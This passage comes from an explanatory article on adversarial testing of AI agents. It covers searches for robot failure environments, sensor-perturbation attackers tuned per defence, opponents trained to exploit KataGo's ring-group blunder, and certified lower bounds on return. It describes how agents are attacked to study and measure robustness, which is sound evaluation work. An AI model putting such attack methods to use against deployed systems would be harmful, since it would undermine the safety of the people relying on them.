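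Q-DEG is a quality-diversity search, which looks for many different failures instead of the single worst one. It works as follows:

1. Run the robot four times in each new environment.
2. Place the environment in one cell of a 100-by-100 grid, according to the activity inside the robot's network at the start of the episode.
3. Calculate the failure rate, but set it to zero if the robot failed all four times.
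4. Favour new environments that have a higher failure rate than earlier ones in the same cell, or that land in a cell with few failures so far.

The aim is to maximise the sum of each occupied cell's highest failure rate, so ten copies of the same failure in one cell count once.

Step 3 removes impossible environments and ensures that there are successful attempts for further training. But four attempts can't distinguish an impossible environment from a very hard one. If the robot's true success rate in an environment is 20 percent, it has a 0.8⁴ = 41 percent chance of failing all four times. At a true success rate of 5 percent, the chance is 81 percent. An environment where the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of counting as "feasibly adversarial", because the robot may both succeed and fail at least once in four attempts.

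The rule makes sense for collecting training data, but in a safety test it would hide many of the levels that matter most. The tester should therefore give levels with no successes more attempts, or try them with a stronger agent.

The rule can also make a weak robot look strong. When the researchers drew environments uniformly from the whole permitted range, with a budget of 3,200 episodes, they found an average of about 179 feasibly adversarial environments for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, the weakest of the three. π0-FAST had the lowest count because it failed so consistently that almost no environments qualified.

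With the same budget, Q-DEG found hundreds of such environments for every model. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that searched only for failures, found about as many for two of the models, but they clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG also found more than CMA-ES on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail. Zhao and colleagues think varied environments act as stepping stones to failures that a narrower search would not reach.

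They then tested the models on environments that each search had found, which they had held out from further training. The original π0.5 succeeded in 98 percent of episodes on the ordinary tasks, 55 percent on environments from CMA-ES and 38 percent on those from Q-DEG. π0-FAST did worse on the CMA-ES environments, at 28 percent, than on the Q-DEG ones, at 55 percent. These figures depend on which environments each search kept, so they can't show how often either model would fail in a real kitchen.

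### Tuning the attacker to the agent

An attacker can also falsify what the agent observes without changing the level. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested simulated robots against attackers that could change each sensor reading slightly at every step. The strongest such attackers are neural networks, and how well they work depends on training settings such as the learning rate.

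The researchers trained agents with six defences and attacked them with 432 configurations of one attack, PA-AD, where each configuration was a different combination of settings. For every defence, they took the strongest 5 percent of configurations, which is about 22, and measured how much the lists overlapped:

Jaccard similarity = configurations on both lists/configurations on either list

If two lists of 22 share four configurations, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.10. The measured similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were often poor against another. A tester who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses it on a second may conclude that the second agent is more robust when the attacker is just badly tuned for that agent. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend tuning attackers separately for each defence.

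Their main results come from three attack methods and 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to about 200 in earlier work. The table shows returns for four of the defences on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Each return under attack is for the strongest attacker of that type.

| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
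| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

A tester who used only the SA-RL attack would conclude that PA-ATLA is more than twice as good as Advis, while one who used only Robust SARSA would rank Advis higher. The lowest returns across all three attacks are 2,155 for Advis and 1,624 for PA-ATLA. Advis is the researchers' own method, and its lead on this robot is uncertain because both figures have standard deviations above 1,000.

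In tests by Andam and colleagues, WocaR-RL has the highest return without an attack and the lowest with one, even though it is meant to protect the agent's worst-case return. Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, and it does not train an attacker alongside the agent. Their original version may not score as low under attack, because Andam and colleagues rewrote the methods' code and used a newer version of the simulator.

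They recommend reporting the minimum return over attackers and the CVaR, which is the mean return against the strongest X percent of attackers, with X stated. The mean and median over all attackers can hide severe failures. In one comparison of five agents, both measures gave the top rank to an agent that earned almost nothing against some attackers, and a lower rank to an agent that had no such collapse. The choice of X can also change which agent ranks higher. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg when CVaR covered the strongest 2 percent of attackers or fewer, and lost when it covered more.

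CVaR over attackers depends on which attackers the tester includes, because attackers, unlike levels, have no natural distribution to draw from. Suppose five attackers out of 100 reduce an agent's return to 0 and the rest leave it at 1,000. CVaR at 5 percent is 0. If the tester adds 100 feeble attackers that also leave the return at 1,000, the worst 5 percent now contains ten attackers, and CVaR rises to 500. The minimum return stays at 0. Anyone reporting CVaR over attackers should therefore publish the full list of attacker configurations.

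Two choices in the study may make the agents look more robust than they are. The researchers summarised the 1,000 episodes against each attacker by the interquartile mean, which drops the worst quarter. An attacker that makes a robot fall in one episode out of five could therefore appear to have no effect. They also used the full set of attackers to choose the training settings for each defence, then reported results against the same set.

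Testing this thoroughly is expensive. Evaluating the six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours for each type of robot. The researchers checked whether a random sample of configurations could do the job more cheaply, using Robust SARSA attacks on PA-ATLA agents. Samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations never found a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger samples came close. A simple calculation shows why. The chance that n random configurations include at least one of the strongest 5 percent is:

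1 − 0.95ⁿ

A random sample of 7 attacker configurations has a 30 percent chance of including at least one of the most damaging 5 percent. The chance rises to 51 percent for 14 configurations, 76 percent for 28 and 94 percent for 56. A tester who can try only a few configurations can start with a random sample and plot the lowest return found against the number tried. If the curve is still falling at the end, the sample was too small.

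### Opponents as attackers

In a game, the attacker can be another player. The tester freezes the agent and trains an opponent solely to beat it. The most famous target is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports opponents that won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

These opponents don't play Go well in general, but they lure KataGo into a serious blunder. Typically, they get it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

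*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions that show a known attack strategy, repeatedly training against new attackers, and switching to a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same strategy. A low win rate for an older opponent is therefore poor evidence that a defence works, so testers have to train a new opponent against the defended agent and report how much training it had.

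KataGo's results against ordinary players didn't reveal the trick for beating it before anyone knew about it. Any opponent who wants to win can use the trick once it is public, so how often positions where it works came up in past games doesn't predict future losses.

### Certified lower bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on the agent's minimum return. A certificate is a mathematical proof that gives a lower bound:

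certified lower bound ≤ true minimum return ≤ lowest return found

If the certificate guarantees a return of 0.4 and the best attack reduces it to 0.7, the true minimum is somewhere between the two.

The proof starts with a single decision. Suppose an agent has two sensor readings, x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, and moves up if 2x − 3y is positive and left otherwise. Here the value is 0.7, so the agent moves up. If an attacker can change each reading by at most ε, the value can fall by at most 5ε. With ε = 0.1, it stays at or above 0.2, so no attacker within that limit can change the move. With ε = 0.15, an attacker can lower it to −0.05 and make the agent move left.

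A neural network has many layers of such calculations. Interval bound propagation, one of the methods that Kohli and colleagues describe, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer in turn. The final limits are valid but often wider than the true range. If they rule out a bad action, that action can't happen, but they may fail to rule out an action that is in fact impossible.

To put a lower bound on the return, the tester has to account for permitted disturbances throughout the episode. In a deterministic maze, the tester finds every move that a disturbance might cause, follows each one to the next cell, and repeats. If the agent normally reaches the goal on step 6 but every possible path reaches it by step 10, then with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, the certified return is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. Long episodes are difficult to certify because the number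 of paths can double at every step. On a slippery floor, the tester also has to account for every way the agent might slip.

The guarantee covers only what the proof assumed, which here is one frozen agent on one maze with sensor errors no larger than ε. It doesn't cover a maze with the lava in a different place, a weak motor or slightly larger errors. The error limits are usually small. In the experiments by Andam and colleagues, the attackers could change each reading by at most 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. Advis uses this kind of bound on the network's output during training, but then estimates the return from sampled episodes, so the returns in the table aren't certified.

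### Are the failures realistic?

The usual objection to adversarial testing is that it ignores how likely each environment is. The search may return a camera angle that no engineer would choose, or sensor errors timed more precisely than any real fault. Fixing such failures can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on environments Q-DEG found, its success rate on those held out for testing rose from 38 to 82 percent, but its success rate on the ordinary tasks fell from 98.4 to 95.6 percent.

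Kohli and colleagues reply that adversarial testing also finds failures that arise naturally. Their best example is the mazes, where the agents failed on layouts that look easy to people. This is a good answer to the objection that searches find only bizarre levels. But a simple maze isn't necessarily a common one, and random sampling almost never produced the mazes that the search found, so whether they matter depends on the environments in which the agent will be used.

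A tester can check how widespread a failure is by making small random changes to the failing level and running the agent on a few hundred of the results. If the agent succeeds on nearly all of them, the failure is limited to very few levels and may never come up by accident. If it fails on most of them, the failure affects a wider range of levels, and the tester can estimate how often they would occur in real use. Even a rare failure needs fixing if the agent has opponents who gain from its mistakes.
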